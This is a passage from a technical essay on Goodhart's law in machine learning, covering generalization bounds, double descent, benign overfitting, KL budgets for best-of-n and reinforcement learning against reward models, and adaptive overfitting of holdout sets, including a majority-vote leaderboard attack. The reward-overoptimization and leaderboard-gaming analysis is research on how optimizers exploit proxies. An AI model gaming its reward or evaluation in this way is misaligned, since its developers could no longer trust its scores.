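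Wilson cites a bound that guarantees, with 95% probability, at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that the best such bounds for image classifiers require heavy changes to training, and that earlier ones for language models covered only compressed systems that wrote ungrammatical text. By treating tokens (words or pieces of words) as the data points instead of whole documents, the paper obtained informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

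Bounds of this type can improve as models grow. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) found this for models of up to about 800 million parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) traces the improvement to two quantities that fall as models grow: the variance of the loss from token to token, and the performance lost by storing the weights less precisely. The ratio of parameters to training tokens stays roughly constant if developers split their computing budget optimally between the two.

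Wilson concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree, arguing that a compression bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem that no theorem proves. Both have a point, because anyone with a trained model can compress it and calculate a valid guarantee without this assumption, but predicting what a larger search will find requires it.

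### Does a larger class mean more Goodhart?

Capacity bounds do not show that more capable optimizers will stray further from the goal. The bounds are upper limits, so searching a larger class allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one. The Inception network had a gap of 14 points on one set of labels and 90 on another, with the same capacity. An optimizer can also become more capable without searching a larger class, either by searching the same class better or by favouring better candidates among those that fit equally well. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger policies overoptimize more against a reward model.

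The argument is somewhat stronger for misspecified objectives. Enlarging the class cannot reduce Δ, the largest difference between the intended loss and the one in use. It may also add candidates that exploit the annotators' mistakes more fully. But Δ is also an upper limit, and the result depends on whether the proxy ranks those candidates first.

This also weakens the case for restricting capacity, one of the remedies in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. A small class still guarantees small sampling errors, despite the random-label experiment, but it offers little protection from a wrong objective. In the newsletter example, the makers had only two filters to choose from, a single bit of choice, and even with unlimited data they picked the one that was 9 points worse.

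## Double descent and benign overfitting

The degree-9 curve passes through all ten readings but predicts worse than a straight line. Large neural networks also fit their training data exactly, which statisticians call *interpolation*, yet they often predict well. If an exact fit can be harmless, then pushing a proxy to its best possible value does not always damage the goal.

### The second descent

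Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern *double descent* in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As a model gets larger, its test error falls and then rises to a peak at the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Beyond the threshold the error falls again, typically below its earlier minimum.

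In one experiment, the classifier for handwritten digits was a weighted sum of random waves, and training chose only the weights. When many sets of weights fitted the data exactly, training chose the set with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 10,000 training digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 waves, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Larger models eventually outperformed the best small one, and the limit of infinitely many waves did best. In a network with one hidden layer and 4,000 training digits, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of training example and class.

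Researchers had described double descent before it had that name. Wilson traces it at least to Manfred Opper's work in the 1990s, and *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) lists Krogh and Hertz (1992) among the first to explain it for linear models.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in modern networks, and not only when they varied model size:

| What grows | Set-up | Result |
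|---|---|---|
| Model size | ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths, CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels | Test error peaks where the network can barely fit the training labels, then falls |
| Training time | A large ResNet18, CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels | Test error falls, rises as training error nears zero, then falls again |
| Sample size | Transformers translating German into English, 4,000 or 18,000 samples | For some model sizes, the larger sample gives a worse test loss |

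They explain all three with *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number. They hypothesize that extra complexity helps when the number is well below or well above the sample size, and may hurt when the two are close. More data can therefore hurt by turning a model that easily fits its sample into one that barely can.

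Wrong labels made the peaks higher, though some peaks appeared even when no labels were wrong. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peaks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and stochastic training may be the reason.

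### Three models on ten points

Sohl-Dickstein's essay illustrates the idea with three models fitted to the same ten points. The model with 4 parameters can't pass through every point, but it gives a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters has just enough to pass through all ten, but it swings to extreme values away from them. The model with 10,000 parameters also passes through all ten and stays smooth between them.

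The degree-9 curve has ten coefficients, so it corresponds to the middle model. At the ten dial settings, its predictions have an error variance of 1, but at a setting of 1.5 the variance is about 38, compared with 0.29 for the straight line. At 11, one step beyond the data, the variance is 184,755, compared with 0.47 for the line. Only one polynomial of degree 9 or less passes through all ten readings, so the experimenter has to accept it, however large its errors are at other settings.

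A larger model can fit the same data exactly in many ways, and training can find a smooth fit among them. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random features, the coefficients had a norm of about 695, on a scale that adjusts for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother. Even joining the ten readings with straight lines would work fairly well. At 1.5, the line averages two readings, so its error variance is only 0.5.

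The population risk in the original example cannot show this improvement because it covers only the ten original settings, where every interpolating curve has a risk of 2.00, however many parameters it has. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, prove that interpolating models cannot have a second descent in error measured only at the training inputs. They offer this as one reason earlier statisticians, who often studied fixed inputs, did not notice double descent.

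### How linear regression hides noise

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the whole curve. Suppose there are n = 100 examples with p independent, normally distributed features of variance 1. The noise also has variance 1. Only the first ten features matter, and the squares of their true coefficients add up to 1. Below the threshold, use ordinary least squares. Above it, use the exact fit with the smallest norm, which *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes is the one that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. The expected excess risk then has two parts:

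cost of noise = p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold, n/(p − n − 1) above it

cost of lost signal = 0 below the threshold, 1 − n/p above it

| Features | Cost of noise | Cost of lost signal | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.09 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

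With 99 to 101 features, the expected error from noise is infinite. Near the threshold, some combinations of features hardly vary within the sample, and fitting the noise with them requires enormous coefficients. Adding features gives the model more ways to fit each random error, so the smallest-norm solution spreads the noise over many directions. A new example's features rarely align with the part of the solution that fits the noise, so the noise has little effect on the prediction.

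But the same process spreads the signal too. With 10,000 features, the model has an excess risk of 1, the same as a model that always predicts zero. Extra data can also hurt, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. In the formulas, going from 50 examples to 90 with 100 features raises the excess risk from 1.5 to 10.1.

### When interpolation is harmless

An interpolating model can keep the signal and lose the noise if its features are unequal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. Two *effective ranks* describe the directions after the first k:

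r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. For noise of variance σ², the cost of noise is then, up to constant factors,

σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

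Overfitting is *benign*, meaning that the excess risk goes to zero as the sample grows, if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero. These conditions require the total variance to be small compared with the sample size, so that the signal is preserved. They also require far fewer important directions than examples, and far more unimportant directions than examples.

Adding 10,000 weak features, each with a variance of 0.001, to the same ten useful ones gives a k* of 10 and an R_k* of 10,000, so the expression in brackets is 10/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.11. A direct approximation of the excess risk also gives about 0.11. This matches least squares on the ten useful features alone, even though the model with the weak features reproduces every noisy label exactly. Together, the weak features have nearly the same effect as a penalty on large coefficients.

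These conditions are demanding. In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances, λ_k = 1/k^α is not benign for any α above 1, while 1/(k ln²(k + 1)) is. Many more variance patterns are benign if the dimension is finite and grows faster than the sample size. The theorem also assumes independent components along the principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly, and they leave the extension to deep learning as an open problem.

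### Tempered overfitting

Overfitting in most interpolating networks is probably not benign. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning procedures by their risk as the sample size goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if it grows without limit or reaches the level of random guessing, and *tempered* if it settles in between.

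Joining the dots with straight lines is tempered, because the average excess risk between readings stays at two-thirds of the noise variance even as the experimenter takes them at ever more closely spaced settings. Interpolating polynomials are catastrophic. Kernel regression predicts from a new input's similarity to the training examples. The paper finds that if the kernel's eigenvalues, which play the same role as the λs above, fall as i^(−α) with α above 1, the risk of an exact fit approaches ασ². The derivation uses approximations that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it.

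The paper also describes large image classifiers trained to tell animals from vehicles after some of the training labels were flipped. In its classification experiments, test error did not fall to the noise-free level as the training set grew, but approached a limit that rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. Networks whose training was stopped early came much closer to benign behaviour. In a simple regression task, test error began to rise once the network started fitting noise and did not fall again, so a second descent with longer training is not guaranteed.

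### Low average error with bad worst cases

Even benign overfitting protects only average performance. Suppose a classifier has fitted every training label, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. An adversary can change an input slightly, and 0.1% of all examples lie within reach of that change. If a mislabelled training example is within reach, the adversary can move the input onto it and get the wrong answer. The chance of this is 39% with 10,000 training examples and over 99% with 100,000.

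*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting uniformly random label noise guarantees this kind of vulnerability once the sample is large enough. When inputs have many dimensions, a simple counting argument like the one above would require enormous samples, but the paper gives an example in which the model's bias toward certain exact fits makes the effect much stronger. In its experiments, naturally occurring label errors did less damage than uniformly random ones.

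*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that adversarial risk becomes very large in the benign regime even when the true function is robust. In the regression example, the cause is the stored noise, which adds roughly σ²n/T to the sum of squared coefficients, where T is the total variance of the weak features. With n = 100 and T = 10, the fitted coefficients have a norm of about 3.2, compared with 1 for the true ones, so the worst small change to an input moves the prediction about three times as far as it should. Benign overfitting requires T/n to go to zero, so this vulnerability grows without limit as the average error disappears.

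### Counting parameters

Curth and colleagues doubt that the second descent contradicts the old U-shaped curve. In an experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once that tree could not grow further, they increased the count by averaging more trees. Adding only leaves or only trees gives a curve with no second descent. The peak appears where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

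Linear regression has a similar hidden switch. Above the threshold, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n features constructed from the inputs in an earlier step, without using the labels. Adding raw features improves these n constructed features but doesn't increase their number.

The paper proposes counting *effective parameters* instead. All the methods it studies predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The number of effective parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. Averaging the k nearest neighbours, for example, uses n/k effective parameters. In the regression table, the number is 100 times the error that noise adds, so it falls from 101 with 200 features to 11 with 1,000. In all three of the paper's case studies, the test errors again form a U-shaped curve when plotted against this measure.

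Curth and colleagues limited their claim to methods other than deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later applied the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of effective parameters on test data also decreased past the threshold. The second descent is real, since the larger models do predict better. But the critique suggests that they do so by behaving like simpler models, so their success is weak evidence that complexity itself is safe.

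### Bigger learners and harder pushes

Sohl-Dickstein draws two opposite remedies from his three models: restrict capacity, or increase it until the proxy and the goal no longer conflict. He says increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning. But he also warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals would be a terrible idea, and the theory supports this warning.

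The theorem on benign overfitting assumes that label errors average to zero for each input. The annotators in the spam example labelled every newsletter as spam, so their errors don't average out. A filter that overfit benignly would approach the best possible predictor of their labels and block almost every newsletter. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that double descent would look the same if the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, as long as the rule looked random to the networks. A large model can store errors that look random as if they were noise, but it will learn and repeat a simple mistake such as labelling every newsletter as spam.

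The theory also assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution, and searching for high-scoring inputs leads away from that distribution. In the regression example, the fitted model can serve as the proxy and the true function as the goal. Moving an input a distance of 1 in the direction that raises the proxy fastest increases the proxy by about 3.2 but the goal by only about 0.3. Moving it the same distance in the best direction for the goal would raise the goal by 1. A proxy can therefore be nearly as accurate as ordinary least squares on average and still be a poor guide for a search.

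Increasing a model's size also differs from optimizing a proxy harder. Beyond the interpolation threshold, training error is already zero, so a larger model scores no better on the proxy. It predicts better on new data because more solutions fit the training data perfectly, and a preference for small norms happens to favour those that generalize better. A school's exam results or a reward model's scores may have no such limit. If a higher score is always available, the optimizer never reaches a set of equally high-scoring options from which to select.

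Training longer is closer to optimizing a fixed proxy harder. In some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs, the test error rose after its first minimum but ended below it, which is a counterexample to the view that more optimization always hurts after some point. A developer who sees the goal getting worse therefore can't be sure that it will keep getting worse. But Nakkiran and colleagues trained their networks on labels that were mostly right, with random errors, and tested them on data from the same source. These results give no reason to expect a recovery when the proxy is systematically wrong.

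### An unrelated use of "benign"

Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign Goodhart" concerns selection by proxy score and has nothing to do with interpolation. It depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and of the discrepancy between goal and proxy.

The normal-noise model from earlier, where the goal has three times the variance of the noise, is an example of benign Goodhart. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.87 across all candidates but only about 0.31 among the top millionth by proxy score, because these candidates' scores are so similar that the differences in their goal values are mostly unrelated to score. Yet the average goal value in this group is 4.3 standard deviations above the overall average, and it keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

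Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the usual assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They find that dependence does not change the kind of outcome if very large values of the goal and of the discrepancy are both rare enough. If only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, dependence can matter a lot, and they construct a case where selecting harder on the proxy makes the goal worse.

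## Information and divergence bounds as optimization budgets

Information and divergence bounds depend on how much searching took place, rather than on the number of candidates available, as capacity bounds do. They work like a budget. A stronger search uses more of it, and the amount used limits how large the gap between the proxy and the goal can be.

### How much a choice depends on noise

Suppose an analyst has m estimates, such as the test scores of m spam filters. Estimate φᵢ has true value μᵢ. After looking at the data, the analyst chooses an index T and reports φ_T. The *selection bias* is the expected value of φ_T − μ_T, which is how much the reported estimate overstates the truth on average.

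Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound this bias using the *mutual information* I between the choice T and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. Its unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If each estimate's error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

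|average of φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ√(2I)

The table applies this to 1,000 worthless candidates, whose estimates are independent normal noise:

| Rule for choosing | Information (nats) | Bound on bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate picked before seeing the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top 500 | 0.69 | 1.18σ | 0.80σ |
| Random pick from the top 100 | 2.30 | 2.15σ | 1.75σ |
| The highest estimate | 6.91 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |

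All four rules select from the same list. Picking at random from the top k of m items uses ln(m/k) nats, which is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power in different units.

The bound also falls when the candidates differ in true quality. Suppose one of the 1,000 is good enough to win in 99% of samples, and the others share the remaining 1% equally. The choice then carries little information about the noise, because the analyst would make the same choice in nearly every sample. That information is at most 0.125 nats, so the bound falls from 3.72σ to 0.50σ.

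A choice can depend heavily on the data without causing any bias. For example, biologists often discard markers that hardly vary before they compare averages. For normally distributed data, a sample's variance is independent of its average, so picking the most variable marker does not bias its average. The bound can be far too pessimistic, however. If the analyst uses one estimate only to decide which of the other, unrelated estimates to report, the information can be close to ln m even though the bias is zero.

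When each estimate is an average of n independent observations, its error has scale σ/√n, and the bound becomes σ√(2I/n). Russo and Zou suggest that an analyst could set an information budget in advance, based on the dataset's size and the tolerable bias. Each look at the data uses up some of the budget, and the guarantee holds only if the analyst stops when the budget runs out.

The capacity of a class limits how much information a search can use from the training data. For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples with fixed inputs, that information is at most about d × ln(en/d) nats. For straight lines that classify 1,000 points in a plane (d = 3), the limit is 20.4 nats, which allows a generalization gap of up to about 10 percentage points. A training procedure that usually returns one of a few similar lines uses less information.

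### Trained models and PAC-Bayes

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend the result to learning algorithms. Let S be a training sample of n independent examples and W the model that the algorithm returns. If every model's loss is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

|average generalization gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

where I(S;W) is the mutual information between the sample and the model. When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, σ is 1/2. An average gap of at most 5 points then allows 5 nats with 1,000 examples and 500 nats with 100,000.

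Unlike the VC dimension, I(S;W) depends on the algorithm and the data distribution as well as the class, so it can differ between the true and random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But I(S;W) is hard to calculate, and it can be infinite for a harmless procedure. If W is the exact average of ten normally distributed readings, I(S;W) is infinite because the readings determine all of W's endlessly many digits. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead uses the information that W carries about one example at a time, which is only 0.05 nats for each of these readings.

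The bound also limits only the average gap over possible samples. At 5 nats, 1,000 examples are enough to keep that average within 5 points. Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 83,000 examples to keep the gap within 5 points in 95% of samples.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do hold with high probability for a single sample. They replace mutual information with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A standard version by Catoni, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents, uses these quantities:

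- P, the *prior*, is a probability distribution over models that the analyst chooses before seeing the data.
- Q, the *posterior*, is any distribution over models, and the analyst may choose it after seeing the data.
- KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q.
- R(Q) and r(Q) are the average population risk and empirical risk of models drawn from Q, with losses between 0 and 1.
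- n is the number of examples, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and λ is a positive number chosen in advance.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ [(λ/n) / (1 − e^(−λ/n))] × [r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ]

Suppose n = 1,000, λ = 400, δ = 0.05 and the empirical risk is 10%. If the posterior is 5 nats from the prior, the population risk is at most 14.6%. At 50 nats, it is at most 28.2%. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a slightly looser version that holds for every λ at once, so the analyst can choose λ after seeing the data.

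The compression bound in Wilson's argument uses the same KL penalty. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which is the bound's penalty for a model with prior weight P(h). Mutual information is closely related, because the average KL divergence from any fixed prior is at least I(S;W).

### The same argument for a fixed proxy

A similar bound applies when the proxy is fixed and the search is over outputs. Let π₀ be the *reference policy*, such as a language model before optimization, and π the policy after optimization. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. Let ξ(y) be the proxy score of output y minus its goal value.

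The proof uses the *Donsker–Varadhan formula*, which implies that for any function f of the outputs,

average of f under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln(average of exp(f) under π₀)

Let f be λ times the amount by which ξ exceeds its average under π₀, where λ is any positive number. If ξ is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Therefore

λ × (rise in the average error) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

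Dividing by λ and setting it to √(2KL)/σ, the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, gives

rise in the average error ≤ σ√(2KL)

Russo and Zou prove their bound with the same formula, which they apply to each possible choice before averaging over the choices.

In the normal-noise model, where the goal has variance 3 and the independent error has variance 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of 2. With a budget of 2 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy raises its average by 4 points. Under the bound, the error accounts for at most 2 of those points, so the goal's average must rise by at least 2, and it actually rises by 3.

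*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the inequality to the reward itself. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy, no training method can raise its average by more than σ√(2KL). This helps explain why earlier experiments found that proxy rewards grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Faster growth would require the reward to have heavier tails under the reference policy.

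### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It is simple enough to calculate the KL divergence directly. Rank every possible output by the share u of outputs that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is nu^(n−1). If there are no ties and every output is very improbable, then

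KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

The worst case for the goal is a proxy whose scores are all error. Best-of-n then selects the largest of n errors:

| n | KL (nats) | Bound on the rise in error | Expected maximum of n normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

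The bound is within about 10% of the true value in each row, so no bound that uses only σ and the KL divergence can be much tighter.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact in every case, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, a policy that always gives the better one is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, but the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely. For n = 16, if no output has a probability above one in a million, it is too high by less than 0.0005 nats. Mroueh extends the upper limit to tied rewards and infinitely many possible outputs. The error bound therefore still holds when it uses the formula, though it sometimes overstates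 the possible error.

In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. Its researchers typically reached about 10 nats using reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence. At 10 nats, the bound allows the average error to rise by up to 4.5σ.

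But OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal". At small divergences, best-of-n achieves more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does, so a limit of 10 nats that suits one method or task may not suit another.

### More data enlarges only one of the budgets

The same proof covers sampling error and the error of a fixed proxy. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so the optimization budget in nats for a given tolerance grows in proportion to n. A fixed proxy's error does not average out, so more data does not change its budget.

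The next table shows how many nats a search can use if the average error may rise by at most 0.1σ. Here σ is the scale of the loss on one example for the samples, and the scale of the error on one output for the proxy.

| Source of error | Scale of the error | Nats available |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 examples | 0.1σ | 0.5 |
| Average over 1,000 examples | 0.032σ | 5 |
| Average over 100,000 examples | 0.003σ | 500 |
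| Fixed proxy | σ | 0.005 |

Even best-of-2 sampling uses 0.19 nats, nearly 40 times the proxy's allowance.

The KL terms also differ in that PAC-Bayes bounds compare distributions over models, while the proxy bound compares distributions over outputs. The first KL divergence can be large even when the second is zero. For example, if a developer swaps two hidden units of a network along with all their connections, the outputs stay the same, but a posterior concentrated on the new weights can be very far from a prior concentrated on the old ones.

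The reverse happens in the newsletter example. Choosing between two filters reveals at most 0.69 nats about the sample, so the risk of overfitting is small. But one filter blocks every newsletter and the other lets them all through, so the KL divergence between them as policies is infinite. A reward model with a good generalization guarantee can therefore still be unsafe for a policy to optimize against.

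### When errors have heavy tails

The proxy bound requires the average of exp(λξ) under the reference policy to be finite for some positive λ. If the error ξ has a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite for every positive λ, so the argument fails.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget offers no protection when the error is heavy-tailed. For any such error with a finite average, some policies raise the average error by an arbitrarily large amount while keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small. One such policy raises the probability of an error above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average error rises by at least about c, because the extra probability goes to errors larger than t, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

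Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Set c = 10:

| Threshold t | Old chance of exceeding it | New chance | New average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 0.0013 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 22 | 0.00002 |

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would take at least 200 nats. In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, except that one output in a million has an enormous error. This raises the average proxy score sharply, but if the goal has light tails, such a small divergence can hardly change the goal's average. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the goal ends up no worse than it would without optimization.

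The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. A language model with a limited output length has only finitely many outputs, so its error can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But its largest errors could still be big enough to make the bound useless.

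They also searched for extreme outputs in a reward model with 7 billion parameters, using a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best text they found scored only slightly above normal, and the reference model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference model, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about that reward model, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

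Heavy tails weaken the bound on selection bias too. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, consider errors about which the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ:

| Candidates | Limit with sub-Gaussian errors | Limit with only a bounded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 32σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 1,000σ |

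For certain heavy-tailed errors, the bias does grow at nearly this rate, so searching a longer list increases it far more than the logarithm in the usual bound implies. Jiao and colleagues replace mutual information with other measures of dependence, depending on how heavy the tails are. When the variance is finite, they use one based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare output common. In the table of thresholds, the chi-squared divergence stays near 100 in every row.

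### A small gap does not mean a better goal

Suppose best-of-16 sampling raises a proxy by 1.5 points and the proxy's error has a scale of 1. The average error could have changed by up to 1.92 points in either direction, so the goal could have fallen by as much as 0.42 points or risen by as much as 3.42. The bound guarantees an improvement in the goal only if the proxy rises by more than the maximum change in average error.

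Calculating that allowance requires σ, which depends on the goal. Developers could estimate the standard deviation of the error by having people judge a sample of reference outputs. But the sample would contain few, if any, of the rare outputs that determine whether the error's tails are light enough for the bound to hold.

Mroueh also derives limits on the true reward when a policy optimizes a proxy for it. If the two rewards never differ by more than ε, the true gain from best-of-16 is at most 1.92σ + 1.56ε, where σ is now the scale of the proxy reward. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, the proxy's gain minus 1.56ε. For normally distributed proxy scores, that is 1.77σ − 1.56ε, so the true reward must increase if ε is below about 1.13σ. However, ε must bound the proxy's error on every possible output, and few developers could establish such a bound for a reward model.

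For reinforcement learning, the limit on the true gain can fall as optimization continues. Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, at some rate κ. If the policies that are best for the proxy and for the true reward are both D nats from the reference policy, the true gain is at most

σ√(2D) − κD

With σ = 1 and κ = 0.3, this limit peaks at 5.6 nats and returns to zero at 22 nats. Beyond 22 nats, the goal must be worse off than it was before optimization. The curve resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, and the paper offers it as an explanation. But this explanation depends mostly on the assumption about overestimation, which the paper does not derive from the way people train reward models.

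Light tails alone do not ensure that the goal keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every goal value. Yet strong selection on the proxy almost always picks candidates from the middle range, because only they can have large errors, so the average goal value can't grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but it tends to 1, because candidates near the top of that range need slightly less error to pass. If the error had variance 4 for every candidate, the average goal value would rise forever, so removing the error from the best and worst candidates makes strong selection less useful.

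Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the goal also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall, even though reward models seem to have light tails. A policy that selects for high error may also produce features that people dislike, so the error grows as the goal gets worse. The KL bound limits the average error, but it allows the goal to fall by as much as the error grows.

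## Repeated use of a validation set

A holdout set stops being a fair check once people use it to choose a model, and most people use it more than once. They test a model, change it in response to the score and test again, so each new version depends a little more on the particular examples in the holdout. The holdout score becomes a proxy that they are optimizing, and it develops its own generalization gap.

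Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, plans for this by splitting the secret test labels into two parts. Entrants receive the test inputs and submit predictions. A public leaderboard scores the predictions against one part, and Kaggle keeps the other for the final ranking. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) write in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the public part. Their paper began the systematic study of *adaptive data analysis*, in which an analyst chooses each query to a dataset based on earlier answers. The analyst can ask for any average over the population, such as a spam filter's accuracy.

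### Fixed and adaptive queries

Suppose a holdout contains n = 10,000 labelled messages and the makers of a spam filter want to test k = 500 filters. If they choose all 500 before seeing any scores, the union bound for a fixed list applies, and with 95% probability every score is within 2.2 percentage points of its true value. This limit grows only as √((ln k)/n), so testing 1,000 filters would raise it to 2.3 points.

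This calculation fails if they use earlier scores to design later filters, because the list then depends on the data. They can fix it by counting every filter they might have tested under every possible pattern of scores. Even if they notice only whether each score is above or below some mark, 500 tests can produce 2^500 patterns. Replacing 500 with 2^500 in the bound gives a limit of 13 points for the next filter. Since ln(2^k) is proportional to k, the limit after k tests now grows as √(k/n).

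### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that really does produce errors of this size, without any data or learning. Suppose the 10,000 secret labels are coin flips, so nobody can predict them with more than 50% accuracy. The attacker then does the following:

1. Submit 500 random labellings and note their scores.
2. Reverse every labelling that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.4% becomes 50.6%.
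3. For each of the 10,000 items, take the majority vote of the 500 labellings.
4. Submit the result.

A random labelling gets 5,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 50, or 0.5 percentage points. After the reversals, the average score is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above 50%, which is 50.4%. Each vote on a given item is therefore right with probability 0.504. Of the 500 votes, an average of 252 are right, with a standard deviation of 11.2. The majority is wrong only if the number of right votes falls below 250, which is 0.18 standard deviations under the average. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, then

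reported accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(0.18) ≈ 57%

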